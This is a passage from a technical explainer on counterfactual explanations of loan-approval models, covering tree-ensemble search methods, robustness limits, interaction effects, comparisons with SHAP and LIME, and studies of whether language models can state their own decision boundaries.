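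Starting the search somewhere else only partly helps. From $40,000 under Model B, the score is already on target, so the distance term pulls the search down towards Mr Jones. The slope is zero on both sides of the threshold and doesn't reflect the drop in score at $35,000, so the search continues past it and back to $32,000. The search is useful only if the program has recorded the approved points along the way.

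A random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Zhou used methods that don't need gradients. These methods try random changes, combine good candidates to make new ones, or look up similar people who got the other decision. None of them is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual.

One remedy is to smooth the trees. Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, replace every split with an S-shaped curve centred on the split value, so that an applicant just below it goes mostly one way and a little the other. Model B becomes

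$$\text{score}\approx 0.40+\frac{0.10}{1+e^{-\sigma(\text{income}-35)}}$$

where σ sets how steep the curve is. With σ = 1, the score at $32,000 rises by about 0.0045 for each extra $1,000, so the search has a direction to follow. The price is accuracy, because the smoothed score at $35,000 is only 0.45. With σ = 10 the curve is much closer to the real step, but its slope at $32,000 is less than a trillionth and the search is stuck again. To limit the damage, Lucic and colleagues use the smoothed trees only for the gradient and check each candidate against the original ones.

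They tested this on four datasets with single trees, random forests and boosted trees. It found a valid counterfactual for every person in all 42 settings, but they had tuned it in each setting until it did. They also compared it with feature tweaking, an earlier method that looks for the smallest change that flips one tree in the forest, though that change may not flip the whole forest. Smoothing gave significantly closer counterfactuals in 20 of 36 settings, and feature tweaking did in 8. The method doesn't show how close the nearest possible counterfactual was.

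Exact search does show this, and it is well suited to trees. Their flat regions are a finite set of boxes, so finding the nearest counterfactual means finding the nearest box with the other decision. A large forest has far too many boxes to list, so Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, describe the problem as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. The variables record whether the applicant goes left or right in each tree. The conditions exclude combinations that no applicant could satisfy, such as an income below $30,000 in one tree and above $40,000 in another. A standard solver can then discard large groups of combinations at once, after showing that none of them could beat the best one found so far.

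For forests of 100 trees with five levels, this took between half a second and three seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset. Parmentier and Vidal also compared feature tweaking's counterfactuals with the true minimum. On six datasets they were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far away as necessary, and on two others feature tweaking found none. In the worst case, an applicant who needed another $1,000 might be told that he needed another $30,000.

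Exact search has become faster since. Khouna and colleagues replace each feature's value with the number of the interval it falls in, since the forest treats all values within an interval the same, and pass the problem to a constraint solver. On ten datasets, their median times ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds including set-up, against 5.8 to 62 seconds for the method of Parmentier and Vidal on the same machines. For banks with many applicants, *Counterfactual Maps* (2026), by Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, instead indexes all of a forest's boxes once and then looks up the nearest suitable box for each applicant.

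If a bank uses a tree ensemble of moderate size, it can truthfully tell Mr Jones that no smaller change would have worked. A nearest counterfactual always lies on the edge of a box, because otherwise he could move back towards his present position without leaving the box. Every numerical feature it changes must therefore stop at a split value. If Mr Jones knows that the model is a tree ensemble, he can infer that his score jumps at $35,000, but not whether there are smaller steps before it.

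The exact nearest counterfactual isn't always sensible. A forest's predictions are more or less arbitrary in regions with little data, and an exact search will find such a region if it is close by. Parmentier and Vidal used an outlier detector to check whether each counterfactual resembled the most typical 90% of people with the better decision. On a dataset of credit card defaults, none of the nearest counterfactuals passed. When the search was restricted to counterfactuals that passed, their average distance from the original point rose from 0.03 to 0.56.

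### Between two cutoffs

Even with a perfect search, nearly identical applicants can get opposite advice when either raising or lowering a feature would lead to approval. Suppose a lender approves unsecured loans of up to $5,000 and secured loans of $10,000 or more, but nothing in between. An applicant who asks for $7,400 is told that she should have asked for $5,000, while her neighbour, who asks for $7,600, is told that he should have asked for $10,000.

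*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that better explanations of the same type wouldn't help. An attribution gives each feature a number, positive or negative, such as the change a counterfactual recommends or the importance score LIME assigns. An attribution method is *recourse-sensitive* if, whenever some input within a distance δ would give a person the outcome they want, the attribution, whatever its length, points towards such an input. The method is *robust* if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the input can't make the attribution jump. The theorem is that for any δ, and any reasonable way of measuring what people want from the model's output, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

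The loan example shows why. Say that applicants can change the amount by up to $3,000.

- Someone who asks for more than $5,000 but less than $7,000 can reach only the small loans, so the attribution has to be negative.
- Someone who asks for more than $8,000 but less than $10,000 can reach only the secured loans, so it has to be positive.
- Anyone from $7,000 to $8,000 can reach both. It may be positive or negative, but it can't be zero, because zero doesn't point anywhere.

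A continuous attribution that is negative below $7,000 and positive above $8,000 must be zero somewhere in between, where zero isn't allowed. The same argument works for any δ from $2,500 up to, but not including, $5,000. With a smaller δ, the people in the middle can't reach either side, so zero is allowed there. With a larger δ, everyone in the gap can reach the secured loans, so the attribution can be positive for all of them.

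The theorem proves only that such models exist, not that every model is like this. If the approved inputs form a convex region (one without gaps or dents), the nearest counterfactual is both recourse-sensitive and robust. Model B meets this condition because it approves everything from $35,000 up. But Fokkema and colleagues show that the conflict already appears with a function as simple as *x*² when the aim is to increase it, and they expect it with most decision trees and neural networks in practical use.

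The advice to both neighbours is correct, and Fokkema and colleagues agree that if one of the properties has to be given up, it should be robustness. Exact ties, such as a request for $7,500, are rare, but many people may be close to one. The problem seems to be that each neighbour hears about only one of the two options. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving the whole set of directions that work. Both neighbours would then receive the same two suggestions, so the advice would no longer change abruptly between them.

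### Asking a language model about its own cutoffs

When a language model makes the decision, one shortcut is to ask it what would have changed that decision. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) examined this practice across several families of models in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* One can check such an explanation by giving the model the altered input in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier decision, and testing whether the decision changes.

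Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured how far the altered input overshoots. This required knowing the true nearest counterfactual, so they used problems small enough to try every possible input. In one, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, with only 1,920 combinations. The others concerned house prices and heart disease, with four features each. The researchers obtained each model's prediction for every combination, and so its complete decision boundary, then asked the model for counterfactuals to its own predictions.

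When asked simply for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave one that worked, but the change was usually far larger than necessary. Although OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, its answers overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 16% of the data's full range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

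Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest change that would alter the prediction and explained how they would measure its size. The models now often made changes that were too small. On the income problem, the average share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and problems, the models found the exact nearest counterfactual 15% of the time on average, up from 3%.

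When Mayne and colleagues reworded the question 50 times for one of the models, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time, so shifts in the boundary with wording probably don't explain most of the failures. Difficulty computing distances doesn't seem to explain them either, since o3 picked the closest of four options in all of 1,000 trials. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own decision and often wrote as if some other model were making it. Telling it to predict its own decisions raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. All seven models are well behind the current ones, so the figures may be out of date, but the more capable of the seven weren't clearly better at this task.

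Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models lack self-knowledge because nothing in their training rewards it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests such training by teaching models to state whether and how their answer would change if a certain passage, such as a hint, were missing from the question. The paper reports that the models' explanations continued to match their behaviour as it changed, even though the training examples described the original model's behaviour. This is encouraging, but a hint is either present or absent, and knowing that its removal would matter is easier than knowing at which income a decision flips. For now, a bank that wants to know where its language model's cutoffs are should vary the input and record the answers.

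### Plotting the score against one feature

The simplest way to show a flat region is to plot the model's score as the feature varies. For Mr Jones, this means holding his debt and education fixed, entering every income from $20,000 to $50,000 in steps of $100, and plotting the 301 scores. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced this as the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. It is a graph of the function *g* from the definition of a feature threshold.

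Under Model A, the plot is a sloping line, and under Model B it is a single step. Mr Jones can read off what a raise to $34,000 would earn him, whether approval continues above $35,000, and whether there are more steps further up. He needs no equation for this and no knowledge of how the model works. The bank only needs to be able to run the model 301 times. The plot can still miss a step up and back down that fits between two neighbouring points, and it shows nothing outside the plotted range. (Methods that reason about the model logically can prove that a whole range of values gives the same decision.)

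The older partial dependence plot averages such curves over many people, which can hide the shape of each person's curve. If half of a bank's customers have a step at $30,000 and the other half have one at $40,000, the average curve has two half-sized steps, even though each customer's curve has a single full-sized step.

Drawing a curve for each person fixes that, but each curve still changes only one feature. Model C approves people with incomes of $34,000 if they have an MBA. Mr Jones has no MBA, so his income curve is the same as under Model B. It is also the same under Model D, which rejects people with debts above $10,000, because he owes $8,000. His debt and education curves are flat at 0.40 under all three models, because each model rejects him at his present income whatever his debt or education. So his curves don't show that an MBA would reduce the raise he needs by $1,000, or that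 new debts could stop him getting the loan.

Other applicants' income curves might reveal the interaction. Under Model C, the curve of an applicant with an MBA has its step at $34,000, so a plot with both curves would show that the effect of income depends on something else. The plot wouldn't show that it depends on the MBA unless the bank also marked which applicants have one.

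## Models that respond only to combinations of features

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. To test this for two particular changes, *a* and *b*, a bank can compare how much *a* adds to the score by itself with how much it adds once *b* is in place:

$$\text{interaction}=(s_{ab}-s_b)-(s_a-s_0)$$

Here *s*₀ is the present score, *s*ₐ and *s*_b are the scores after *a* alone and *b* alone, and *s*ₐb is the score after both. Let *a* be a raise to $34,000 and *b* an MBA. Under Model C, the raise adds nothing to Mr Jones's score without the MBA and 0.10 with it, so the interaction is 0.10. Swapping the two changes gives the same interaction, since the MBA adds nothing at $32,000 and 0.10 at $34,000. Under Model A, the raise adds about 0.07 with or without the MBA, so the interaction is zero.

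The result depends on the size of the changes. If the raise is to $35,000, Model C approves Mr Jones with or without an MBA, and the interaction is zero again. So a single result of zero doesn't show that two features never interact.

A decision can also depend on a combination of features when those features don't interact in the model's score. Suppose a raise and a repayment each add 0.05 to Mr Jones's score of 0.40, and together add 0.10. He needs both changes if the bank's cutoff is 0.50, but either one is enough if the cutoff is 0.45. The need for both therefore comes from the bank's choice of cutoff and not from the model.

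### Both changes, either change, or exactly one

The table shows three simple rules that would refuse Mr Jones as he is. In the top two rows, the first change is a raise just big enough to meet the income requirement, and the second is a repayment just big enough to meet the debt requirement. The bottom row is a crude fraud check in a country with two regions. Mr Jones has an address in one and a phone number from the other. The first change here is a new address, and the second is a new number.

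| Whom the bank approves | No change | First change only | Second change only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who earn at least $34,000 and owe at most $6,000 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| People who earn at least $35,000 or owe at most $4,000 | Refused | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| People whose address and phone number are from the same region | Refused | Approved | Approved | Refused |

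A set of counterfactuals may fill in some or all of the four cells in each row. White and d'Avila Garcez list nearness and sparsity (changing few features) among the usual aims of a counterfactual search, and Mothilal and colleagues add variety as another aim.

When Mr Jones has to meet both requirements, the nearest counterfactual is an income of $34,000 with a debt of $6,000, at distance 4. This does not show whether a raise to $40,000 would have been enough by itself, because that change is farther away, at distance 8. If an exact search for the fewest changed features returns two features, then no change to a single feature would have worked, however large. A varied set of counterfactuals might include an income of $37,000 with a debt of $3,000, and all of them would include both a raise and a repayment. Someone who saw several would probably guess that both were necessary.

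When either change is enough, the nearest counterfactual is the raise to $35,000, at distance 3, and the explanation doesn't mention the applicant's debt. The two changes tie in a search for the fewest changed features, which returns whichever it reaches first. Generating a varied set of counterfactuals helps most in this case, because the set would contain both the raise and the repayment.

The fraud check follows an exclusive-or rule: exactly one of the two changes must happen. A nearest or sparse search returns either the new address or the new phone number, and a varied set includes both as separate options. Mr Jones would get the same kind of list from the bank that accepts either a raise or a repayment. But if he gets a raise and also pays off debt, he still gets his loan, while if he moves house and also changes his number, the bank refuses him again. A list of minimal changes can't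 show him this difference because it never includes making both changes, which is unnecessary under the first rule and doesn't produce a counterfactual under the second.

### Features that matter only in a certain range

The table shows Model C's decisions for Mr Jones:

| | Income $33,000 | Income $34,000 | Income $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MBA | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| MBA | Refused | Approved | Approved |

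The nearest counterfactual, the raise to $35,000, is also the sparsest. A varied set could add the smaller raise with the MBA, from which Mr Jones could work out that the degree is worth $1,000 of income to him. But the MBA affects the decision only for incomes from $34,000 up to $35,000, and the two counterfactuals don't show where that range begins, so he couldn't tell whether the MBA would also be enough at $33,500.

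A feature can also affect a model's score only in a range where it never changes the decision. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) gives the example of a model in which years of employment matter only for people who earn less than $34,000. Suppose Mr Jones has been employed for two years, the cutoff is 0.50, and the bank's scores are as follows.

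| | Income $32,000 | Income $34,000 | Income $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed for 2 years | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Employed for 5 years or more | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Three more years of employment would add 0.03 to his score at his present salary and nothing at a salary of $34,000. Employment and salary therefore interact, but no minimal counterfactual changes his employment, because no length of employment gets him over the cutoff. A varied set of counterfactuals might include one with a $35,000 salary and six years of employment, which would wrongly suggest that the extra years had helped. If the bank later lowered its cutoff to 0.43, three more years of employment would get him the loan without a raise.

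White and d'Avila Garcez want an explanation to account for the score as well as the decision, so they count this as a failure. It doesn't matter to someone who cares only about whether he gets the loan at the current cutoff.

### Conditions that the applicant already meets

Model D is stricter for him because the raise to $35,000 works only while his debt stays within the $10,000 limit. He owes $8,000, so he currently meets this enabling condition.

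No set of minimal counterfactuals for Mr Jones can reveal this limit. Any altered version of him that Model D approves earns at least $35,000 and owes at most $10,000. If that version's debt differs from his actual $8,000, changing it back keeps him approved, brings him closer to the real Mr Jones and leaves one fewer feature changed. A counterfactual that changes his debt is therefore never minimal. Neither is one that changes whether he has an MBA or raises his income beyond $35,000. The only minimal counterfactual is an income of $35,000, the same as under Model B, which ignores debt.

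The argument holds for any model in which improving a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. A minimal change then never makes a feature worse, because reversing the worsening would keep the approval and shorten the distance. To find the limit, someone has to try an income of $35,000 together with a debt above $10,000. This makes the debt worse and ends in a refusal, so no search for counterfactuals would report it. The same is true for any other distance that always shrinks when a change is undone.

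A varied set of counterfactuals can include changes that aren't minimal, such as an income of $36,000 with a debt of $9,500. But it contains only cases that the model approves. If Mr Jones received twenty of them and noticed that none had a debt above $10,000, he couldn't tell whether this was a rule or a coincidence.

A neighbour who earns $32,000 and owes $12,000 would learn about the debt limit from her nearest counterfactual, which is an income of $35,000 with a debt of $10,000. Model D requires her to change both. Mr Jones already meets the debt requirement, so to him the same model seems to require only a raise. A bank that published counterfactuals for a range of applicants would therefore reveal its debt limit, even though a letter to Mr Jones doesn't.

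Two counterfactuals can look equally good even though only one of them depends on other features keeping their values. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use a model with three yes-or-no features that gives a positive answer if the first two are both "yes", or if the third is. The input has "yes" for the first feature only. Switching either the second or the third feature to "yes" reverses the decision. But switching the second works only if the first stays "yes", while switching the third works whatever the values of the other two.

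They also measured how many features had to stay fixed in models trained on real data. For 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, on 21 datasets with 27 features on average, reversing the decision required changing about two features, and guaranteeing the new decision required keeping about eight more at their present values. For small neural networks, the averages were about two changed and 21 kept fixed. The guarantee must hold for every possible combination of values for the remaining features, including combinations that no real person has, so these figures probably overstate how many conditions would matter to an applicant. A letter that names only the two changed features still seems to leave out a good deal.

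Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an example from a decision tree that learned from German credit records. The counterfactual tells a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. This works as long as the applicant doesn't also open a checking account. A person who goes to a bank to open one account could easily open the other on the same visit, and nothing in the counterfactual warns against it. (Explanations that use rules or logical proofs can state such conditions, and have their own sections below.)

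Amgoud and Cooper distinguish two guarantees for counterfactuals. Under weak validity, the change reverses the decision if all other features stay the same. Under strong validity, it reverses the decision whatever the other features are. By their classification, nearly all existing methods offer only the weak guarantee. They also prove that no method can always find a counterfactual made up of new feature values that has the strong guarantee. None exists for the fraud check, because a new address or a new phone number does not reverse the decision if the other changes too, and neither does changing both. Some counterfactuals must therefore depend on enabling conditions, but the bank could still state those conditions.

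### Two sufficient reasons at once

*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) defines a decision as overdetermined when two or more sufficient causes of it are present. The bank in the earlier example refuses anyone who earns less than $34,000 or owes more than $6,000. Mr Jones's refusal is overdetermined because his income and his debt are each enough to get him refused.

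His income and his debt were each enough to cause the refusal, so changing only one of them has no effect. If the bank plots his score against his income and then against his debt, both curves are flat, and a careless reader would conclude that neither feature contributed to the refusal. Anyone who tests one feature at a time will make this mistake, which is a serious weakness in a method for finding causes.

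Asher and colleagues use "overdetermined" in nearly the opposite sense, for a decision that several different changes would each reverse. Under the rule that would accept Mr Jones after either a raise or a repayment, his refusal is overdetermined in their sense, but his low income causes it only in combination with his debt.

### How counterfactuals compare with importance weights

A counterfactual that changes both features shows that neither change alone is enough, provided the bank states that the counterfactual is irreducible. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use this to argue that counterfactuals handle combinations better than the main alternative, which scores each feature's importance.

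They compare counterfactuals with SHAP, a popular method that calculates such numbers from Shapley values, an idea from game theory. SHAP starts with every feature at a replacement value and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. It credits each feature with the resulting change in the output, then averages each feature's credits over all possible switching orders.

In their examples, an input has three features, *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃, each with a value of 1 and a replacement value of 0. The decision is "yes" if the score is at least 1. The table gives the weights for the decision and the irreducible sets of changes that reverse it. The bottom row is an addition to their examples.

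| Score | Weights of *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ | Irreducible sets |
|---|---|---|
| *A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {*A*₁, *A*₂} |
| *A*₁*A*₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {*A*₁}, {*A*₂} |
| *A*₁ + *A*₂ − 2*A*₁*A*₂ − *A*₁*A*₃ − *A*₂*A*₃ + 3*A*₁*A*₂*A*₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {*A*₁}, {*A*₂}, {*A*₃} |
| *A*₁*A*₂*A*₃ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | {*A*₁}, {*A*₂}, {*A*₃} |

With the score in the top row, the decision stays "yes" as long as *A*₁ or *A*₂ is 1. It is overdetermined, so reversing it requires changing both features. With the score *A*₁*A*₂, the decision needs both features, so removing either one reverses it. The weights are the same in both cases. In the overdetermined case, whichever of the two features comes first gets all the credit, because the decision becomes "yes" at that point. When the decision needs both, whichever comes last gets all the credit. Each feature comes first in half of the orders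 and last in the other half, so its average is 0.5 in both cases. The irreducible sets do differ, so someone who wants the decision reversed can tell from them whether both features must change or only one.

The weights can also be misleading for *A*₃. If SHAP explains the score in the top row rather than the decision, *A*₃ gets a weight of 10 and the other two features get 6 each, although *A*₃ never affects the decision. With the long formula, *A*₃ gets a weight of 0 for the decision, although changing *A*₃ alone reverses the decision. This is because switching on *A*₃ turns the decision to "yes" in two of the six orders and to "no" in two others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

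Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same problem with real loans from Lending Club, an online lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and simulated a bank that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 23%. For one refused applicant, they replaced only the loan amount and the income with average values. The SHAP weights were 0.5 for each feature, and either change alone was enough for approval. If the cutoff were 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would need both changes, but the weights would be the same. A logistic regression adds up the features' contributions before converting the total to a probability, so the need for both changes came from the cutoff.

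When the model uses all twelve features, SHAP ranks the same features as most important for this applicant and for another one. But this applicant has fifteen irreducible explanations and the other has six, and they have only one in common.

This is a convincing case against explaining a decision with one number per feature. It works because an irreducible pair of changes tells us the decision in all four cases: the bank refuses the applicant as he is, refuses him after either change alone, and approves him after both. So irreducible sets show when both changes are necessary, and therefore when the refusal is overdetermined. They also show when either of two changes is enough, if the bank gives the applicant the full list of sets and not just one.

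But when a single change reverses the decision, the list doesn't show what happens if another change is made with it. For example, the bottom two rows of the table have identical lists. With the score *A*₁*A*₂*A*₃, changing *A*₂ and *A*₃ together reverses the decision, as changing either one does. With the long formula, changing both leaves the decision unchanged. In this case, the importance weights distinguish the two models.

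The gap also hides Model D's debt limit. Suppose the replacement values are an income of $35,000 and a debt of $12,000. Changing only the income reverses the decision, but changing both features doesn't. The bank still reports only the income, because a set that contains a smaller working explanation can't be irreducible. The search procedure of Fernández-Loría and colleagues skips such sets once it has found the smaller one. They write that a counterfactual identifies what affects the decision given specific values of the other features, but the explanation doesn't show which of those values the applicant must keep.

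The list is partly successful for Model C because each feature has only one replacement value. It can include the raise to $35,000 or the raise to $34,000 with an MBA, depending on which income the bank chose, but never both.

### Joint causes and responsibility

In *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, Bertossi (2020) treats feature values that change together in a counterfactual as a joint cause of the decision. Like Fernández-Loría and colleagues, Bertossi looks for minimal sets of features, from which nothing can be removed, but allows each feature to take any new value, not just one replacement. This leaves out Model C's second route, income with an MBA, which is never a minimal set because some raise in income is enough by itself.

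Bertossi also gives each feature value a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains the value, or 0 if no minimal set contains it. When Mr Jones needs both a raise and a repayment, his income and his debt each have a responsibility of 1/2. Each is the other's contingency set, Bertossi's term for what else has to change. When either change alone is enough, each has a responsibility of 1. Responsibility therefore separates the two cases that SHAP's weights do not distinguish, while also giving one number per feature.

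Responsibility doesn't pick up enabling conditions, though, as Bertossi's own example shows. An input has three yes-or-no features with the values 0, 1 and 1. Changing the second feature reverses the decision, so its responsibility is 1, and the other two have a responsibility of 0. The decision is still reversed if either the first or the third feature changes as well. But changing all three restores the original decision, so the two features with a responsibility of 0 can together undo the effect of changing the second.

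Bertossi's programs can also list every counterfactual instance, minimal or not. In this example, three of the seven possible alterations are counterfactual instances, and a reader of the full list can see that changing all three features isn't one of them. With twenty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a million alterations to consider.

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) are less favourable to counterfactuals in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. They survey ways of explaining surrogate models, which are fast stand-ins for slow engineering simulations. In a table of methods, they rate counterfactuals "difficult" for analysing features together, while SHAP and LIME get "possible" and a few others get "yes". The table is adapted from an earlier one, and a one-word rating isn't much evidence. But the rating fits the needs of engineers, who usually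 want to know how far an output moves when two design variables change together. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) similarly criticises counterfactual methods for showing what changed without measuring how much of the shift came from interactions. A single counterfactual supplies only two of the four scores needed for the interaction formula.

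## Adding a local equation to the counterfactual

White and d'Avila Garcez built CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression) to supply the equation they find missing from counterfactuals. It would give Mr Jones the changes that would have reversed his refusal and an equation for the scores of applicants who resemble him. White and d'Avila Garcez read Woodward as requiring both. CLEAR also reports how far the equation is from the model at the points where the decision changes.

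### How CLEAR builds and checks its equation

CLEAR first searches each feature separately. It changes the feature from the applicant's actual value in regular steps, keeping the others fixed, and queries the model until the decision changes. For Mr Jones's income, the change needed is $3,000.

Next, CLEAR generates synthetic applicants, 50,000 by default, has the model score them, and keeps only about 200. The 200 nearest to Mr Jones might all be refused, so CLEAR takes equal numbers of the nearest applicants from three bands of scores: below the cutoff, around it and above it. This neighbourhood stretches from Mr Jones to just past the point where the decision changes. It is less local than it could be, but White and d'Avila Garcez argue that a counterfactual explanation has to cover this range anyway.

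CLEAR then fits an equation to the 200 scores by stepwise regression, which adds or drops one term at a time to improve the fit. The equation can contain features, their squares, products of two features, and indicators, which are 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. The equation must reproduce the applicant's actual score, and the user can require it to include particular terms.

Finally, CLEAR uses the equation to predict what the searches found. It fills in the applicant's actual values for all features but one, sets the score to the cutoff, and solves for the remaining feature. The gap between the two answers is the counterfactual fidelity error:

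$$\text{fidelity error}=|\,\text{estimated change}-\text{actual change}\,|$$

*Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2020), the slides for a talk on the method, gives the fidelity error in standard deviations of the feature. In one example, a neural network gives a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. According to the equation, the patient's glucose would have to fall by 0.512 standard deviations to bring the probability down to 0.5. The search found that it had to fall by 0.557, so the error is 0.045. The error is larger in White and d'Avila Garcez's sample report for another diabetes prediction, where the actual figure for glucose is −1.08 and the estimate is −0.72, an error of 0.36.

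The equation in that report also has a term that multiplies insulin by age, so the effect of a patient's insulin on the model's score depends on the patient's age. CLEAR measures both features as differences from their averages, which makes the term zero for a patient of average age, whatever their insulin. The term shifts the effect of extra insulin in one direction for older patients and in the other for younger patients. This describes the model's scores and may not reflect any medical relationship.

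A yes-or-no feature has no boundary value to solve for, so CLEAR instead compares the model's score after the change with the equation's. In an example from White and d'Avila Garcez, a model gives someone a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raises this to 0.57. The equation predicts 0.61, so the error is 0.04.

### The comparison with LIME

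LIME, which some laypeople used successfully in the experiment with saddle-shaped functions, also fits an equation around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it as a search for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *x* is the input, each *z* is an altered version of it, *f* is the model's score and *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*. The exponential is a weight that shrinks with distance, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. LIME therefore keeps distant samples but gives them little weight, whereas CLEAR discards most of its samples and weights the rest equally. Ω penalises complicated explanations, for example by capping the number of features. In practice *g* is nearly always linear.

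White and d'Avila Garcez compared the two methods on five public datasets. They counted a boundary estimate as correct if its fidelity error was below 0.25, and left out changes that would take a feature outside the range of the training data. They ran each test on 100 predictions and repeated it 20 times with new synthetic data. The table gives the share of correct estimates.

| What the model predicts | Model | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, also fitted to the boundary points |
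|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Neural network | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Species of iris | Support vector machine | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | Neural network | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 14% | 54% | 81% |

On average, LIME got 20% right and CLEAR got 62%. The last column, which averages 79%, comes from an optional step that adds the boundary points from the searches to the regression data, each with ten times the usual weight. These figures are partly circular, because CLEAR is then tested on points it was fitted to. They show that the equation can be made to pass near the known boundary points, which is useful to someone who wants the equation and the counterfactuals to agree. The middle column is a better measure of how accurate the equation is when it hasn't been fitted to those points.

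White and d'Avila Garcez concede that LIME was not designed to find boundaries, but argue that anyone who accepts Woodward's standard should want an explanation to pass this test. They also gave LIME more samples than usual and tried several widths. On the credit data, LIME's equations put more than 94% of the test cases on the right side of the cutoff but were off by 0.08 on average. For Mr Jones under Model A, where the score rises in a straight line, an estimate of 0.48 instead of 0.40 would move the predicted boundary from $35,000 to $32,600.

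Much of CLEAR's advantage seems to come from its choice of neighbourhood. CLEAR's fidelity stayed well above LIME's when White and d'Avila Garcez removed all the squared and interaction terms, but fell when they used the nearest synthetic points without balancing them.

The allowed error is also large. If incomes have a standard deviation of $10,000, any estimate between $32,500 and $37,500 counts as correct for Mr Jones, including one that implies he needs another $600.

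### A jump that comes out as a slope

Model B, which ignores income below $35,000, shows what the fidelity error can miss. Suppose that only income varies and that the synthetic incomes are $2 apart. The hundred refused incomes nearest to Mr Jones all lie within $100 of his own, and the hundred nearest approved incomes run from $35,000 to $35,200. There is nothing in between. A straight line through his actual score that best fits these points is

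$$\text{score}\approx 0.40+\frac{\text{income}-32}{31}$$

It reaches the cutoff at about $35,100, so the fidelity error is only $100, or 0.01 standard deviations. But it is almost exactly the formula for Model A. An applicant who received it would wrongly think that a partial raise had brought him closer to a loan, and the small error would make him more confident of this.

LIME does worse here. If the altered incomes are spread evenly over a wide range, no choice of σ makes its line reach the cutoff below $42,000. With a small σ, nearly all the weight falls on refused incomes, so the line is almost flat, and with a large σ, the line is too shallow because it has to fit long flat stretches on both sides of the jump. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear close to the input. They suggest estimating each explanation's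 faithfulness and showing the estimate to the user.

CLEAR could describe Model B perfectly if its equation included an indicator for incomes of $35,000 or more. White and d'Avila Garcez allow such terms, and CLEAR's search has already found that threshold. But if a model's score also jumped at $33,000 without changing the decision, the search would miss that jump. Someone would have to suspect it and add another indicator by hand.

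Later methods can place the breaks automatically. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaces LIME's straight line with multivariate adaptive regression splines, which add up "hinges" of the form max(0, income − *t*) and max(0, *t* − income). The procedure picks each break point *t* from the sampled values, and it can multiply hinges to represent interactions. The two-unit network that imitates Model B is also a sum of hinges. Such a sum turns the jump into a steep ramp, which could be only a few dollars wide with enough samples near $35,000.

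Across five datasets and three types of model, the typical error of the hinged equations was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON uses the same sampling but a linear equation, so the comparison with it is a better measure of what the hinges add. The benefit varied with the model. On credit data at LIME's default width, the error fell from LEMON's 0.145 to 0.090 for random forests, whose predictions change in jumps, but only from 0.321 to 0.308 for neural networks. The method doesn't search for counterfactuals. It also adds up the terms for each feature into a single contribution at the end, and Mr Jones could not see a threshold from that number, so he would need to see the hinges.

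An equation's average error can hide where it goes wrong, whatever form the equation takes. White and d'Avila Garcez found this on the income data when they ran their own regression without forcing the curve through each person's actual score. The regression explained 97% of the variation in the neighbourhood and put 98% of cases on the right side of the cutoff, but only 59% of its boundary estimates were correct.

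Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a similar problem close to the input. Burger fitted a logistic equation around each of 50 inputs on the decision boundary of a two-feature neural network, then compared the equation's probabilities with the network's at new points. The average squared gap was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood (a typical gap of about 0.23) and 0.109 close to the input (about 0.33). Only about 4% of the test points lay that close, so they hardly affected the average. CLEAR's curve has to pass through the input, so it can't be wrong there. Under Model B, its error is between the input and the boundary, where neither the regression nor the fidelity check has any points.

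The bank could remedy this for Mr Jones by comparing the equation with the model at every $100 between $32,000 and $35,000, which would take 31 queries. But it might as well then show him a plot of the scores.

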